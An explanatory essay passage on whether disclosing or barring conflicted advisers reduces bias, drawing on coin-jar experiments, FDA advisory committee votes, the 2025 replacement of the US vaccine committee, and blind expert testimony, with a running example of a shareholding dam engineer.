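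Evidence on American doctors suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on the size of the stake. Deck and Tracy cite a study of states that required public disclosure of drug companies' payments. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. In another study they cite, a later federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Disclosure may persuade people to give up small benefits but not the arrangements most likely to influence them.

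Professional norms may also matter. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure usually reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms are to put clients first. Among ordinary participants playing advisers, it tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Sah argues that disclosure reminds advisers of how they think their role requires them to behave. The coin-jar figures therefore may not apply directly to a licensed engineer.

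Disclosure can help the listener too, if there is somebody else to ask. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online, using simulated advice based on the average suggestions in the original experiment. The errors below are again measured against unbiased advisers' estimates of what the jars held.

| Advice received | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| One biased adviser, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
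| One biased adviser, conflict not disclosed | $4.85 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, conflict not disclosed | $3.97 |
| One unbiased adviser, described as paid for accuracy | $3.56 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, conflict disclosed | $2.75 |

Disclosure made people's guesses worse when they had one adviser but better when they had two, because they could then tell whom to rely on. This was true even though the biased adviser's suggestions were higher after disclosure. The 2011 follow-up by Cain and colleagues likewise found that putting biased and unbiased advice side by side helped people discount the biased advice enough. Telling Robertson's participants the average size of the bias, $7.68, did not help. Some subtracted it, but others ignored the adviser and used their own much worse guesses.

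Robertson also warns that disclosure can scare people away from sound advice. Participants who received unbiased advice had an average error of $4.77 when falsely warned of a conflict, $4.71 when told nothing about the adviser's pay, and $3.56 when told that the adviser was paid for accuracy. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the reassurance rather than the warning, so an engineer with no stake should say so.

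### What separates the two groups of results

Disclosure tends to help when it leads advisers to change their stakes or people to change advisers. It tends to fail when the adviser keeps the stake and the listener, with nobody else to ask, must judge how much to discount the advice.

Deck and Tracy's own experiment at first seems not to fit. In a small market, clients chose between advisers using star ratings from earlier clients. Advisers earned 75 cents each time a client chose them, plus 50 cents if the client then picked jar A over jar B. An extra star made a client about 32 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser, so advisers gained from good ratings. Without disclosure, the advisers showed no measurable bias towards jar A. With disclosure, they valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B.

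Clients in this market could switch advisers, but every adviser had the same conflict and none could give it up. Disclosure therefore did not help clients choose between advisers, and it may have made advisers less restrained by concern for their reputations. The bias was small compared with the jars' value of about $18, and in the most cautious analysis it could fairly easily have arisen by chance. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that disclosing a stake every adviser shares does little good.

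Some disclosures have little effect on trust or behaviour. In a randomised field experiment published in 2021, Rose, Sah, Robertson and colleagues told real patients about their doctors' ties to industry. Deck and Tracy, who cite a 2019 version, report that patients became more aware of the ties but were no less likely to keep their appointments, and that their trust in the doctors did not change. This is some reassurance that disclosure doesn't drive patients away from care, but it also gives little reason to expect patients to act on what they learn.

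The timing of a disclosure may matter as much as its content. If the council asks about shareholdings when it advertises the job, an engineer with a few shares may sell them, and the council can hire somebody else if she refuses. If it asks after she has delivered her report, it can only guess how much to discount her advice. Asking early also gives her a reason to look for loopholes, such as transferring the shares to her husband, so the question should cover her family too.

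### Barring advisers who have a stake

Excluding an adviser who has a conflict spares the listener from judging how much to discount the advice, but it also removes what the adviser knows. In Robertson's experiment, people with no adviser made errors 50% larger than people with a biased adviser who had disclosed the conflict. Robertson points out that a ban may leave people without advice, because the party that creates the conflict often subsidises the adviser. For example, a free consultation with a builder's engineer may be the only one a small town can afford.

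Suppose a failure would cost £45 million, and there is a 0.5 chance that the shareholder says "replace" regardless. The town's expected cost is £9 million if it consults nobody, £6.75 million if it follows her advice, and £3.5 million if it follows the advice of an equally skilled engineer who has no stake. A less skilled independent engineer would do better than the shareholder only if he were right at least 68 times in 100. If a failure would cost £100 million, he would have to be right about 80 times in 100, because the shareholder rarely passes an unsafe dam and that mistake now costs more.

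The best-known evidence on how financial ties affect real decisions comes from committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If half of the members without ties supported a drug, about 60 per cent of those with an exclusive tie would. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had odds nearly five times those of members without ties, so about 83 per cent of them would support the drug in the same example.

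Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to support it than members with no ties. Competing stakes may partly cancel each other out, or companies may compete to hire the experts with the best judgement. But the estimate for these members was 1.16, and the data do not rule out a real effect as large as the one for exclusive ties. Companies may also hire people who already think well of their drugs, so the votes are not proof that the money changed anyone's mind.

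Excluding members with conflicts of interest may change few decisions, even if the conflicts sway their votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) recalculated the votes at FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 without the members who had conflicts. Support for the drug under review usually fell, but the majority never changed sides. The recalculation does not account for any influence those members had on their colleagues during the discussion.

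Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a conflict-of-interest rule should distinguish between kinds of tie. An engineer who has worked for builders, repair firms and dam owners is probably a safer choice than one whose only client is the firm that would build the new dam.

### The US vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines, and its recommendations affect what insurers must cover. Kennedy said that persistent conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines and that only replacing all its members would restore public confidence.

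The case for removing members does not depend on proving that any of them was corrupt, because the committee's decisions affect very large sales and parents can't check its reasoning. In 2000 a congressional investigation criticised the committee over a rotavirus vaccine that the manufacturer had withdrawn the year before because of a link to bowel obstruction in infants. Four of the eight members who voted for guidelines on the vaccine's use had ties to companies working on rotavirus vaccines, but those companies were developing rival products, so it isn't obvious which way the ties would have swayed their votes.

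Such conflicts had become much rarer by 2025. In a study published in *JAMA* that August, Pham-Kanter, now writing as Genevieve Kanter, and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict fell from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Since 2016 it had averaged 6.2 per cent per meeting, or about one member in a committee of 17. Most of these conflicts involved research funding, and fewer than 1 per cent of members reported personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees. Members with a conflict already had to abstain from the relevant votes. The study could count only what members reported, so it may have missed some ties, but a claim that many went unreported would need separate evidence.

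A rule that excluded members with current conflicts would therefore have removed about one person from a typical meeting. Removing everyone also deprived the committee of the other sixteen members' expertise, and two of the replacements had stakes of their own, having been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Kennedy's supporters could argue that years of working with manufacturers and health agencies may give a whole field the same outlook, even when nobody has a conflict to declare. That would be a reason to add some outsiders, but not to replace everyone at once, because a committee needs people who can tell a good objection from a bad one.

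In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. In March 2026, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, a federal judge in Boston suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's votes. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the law that requires such committees to be fairly balanced, and that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The preliminary ruling concerned how Kennedy had chosen the new members and did not address whether the old ones had conflicts.

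The case is a poor test of exclusion in general, because Kennedy cited conflicts of interest to justify removing many people who had none. It does show that the choice of replacements matters at least as much as the removals, so a town should know who else will inspect the dam before it bars the shareholder.

### Experts who do not know who hired them

An institution can sometimes keep an expert but hide the information that would bias them. Robertson proposed this for American courts, where each side normally hires its own experts, and called it blind expertise. A litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion. The intermediary picks a qualified expert, who studies the case and writes a report without knowing which side asked for it. The expert therefore can't lean towards the side that is paying, the way the forensic psychologists did in Murrie and colleagues' experiment.

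Litigants will pay for blind experts only if juries find them more convincing. Robertson and David Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. For some jurors, one expert was a blind expert. With two ordinary experts, 46 per cent of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. That would raise the share finding negligence to about 63 per cent if the blind expert testified for the patient, or lower it to about 30 per cent if they testified for the doctor. Using a blind expert also changed the damages by more than $100,000.

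The experiment measured how persuasive blind experts are and did not test whether they are more accurate. Jurors can reasonably trust them more as long as the litigant cannot keep hiring blind experts and present only the one who agreed. The court would therefore need to know how many opinions the litigant had bought.

Blinding counters loyalty to a client, but an engineer who owns shares still knows that she owns them. To keep the shares from biasing her, the council would have to hide which dam the evidence came from. That is possible when a laboratory tests numbered cores, but not when someone inspects the dam itself. The council could therefore send the cores to a laboratory under code numbers and have an engineer with no shares do the inspection.
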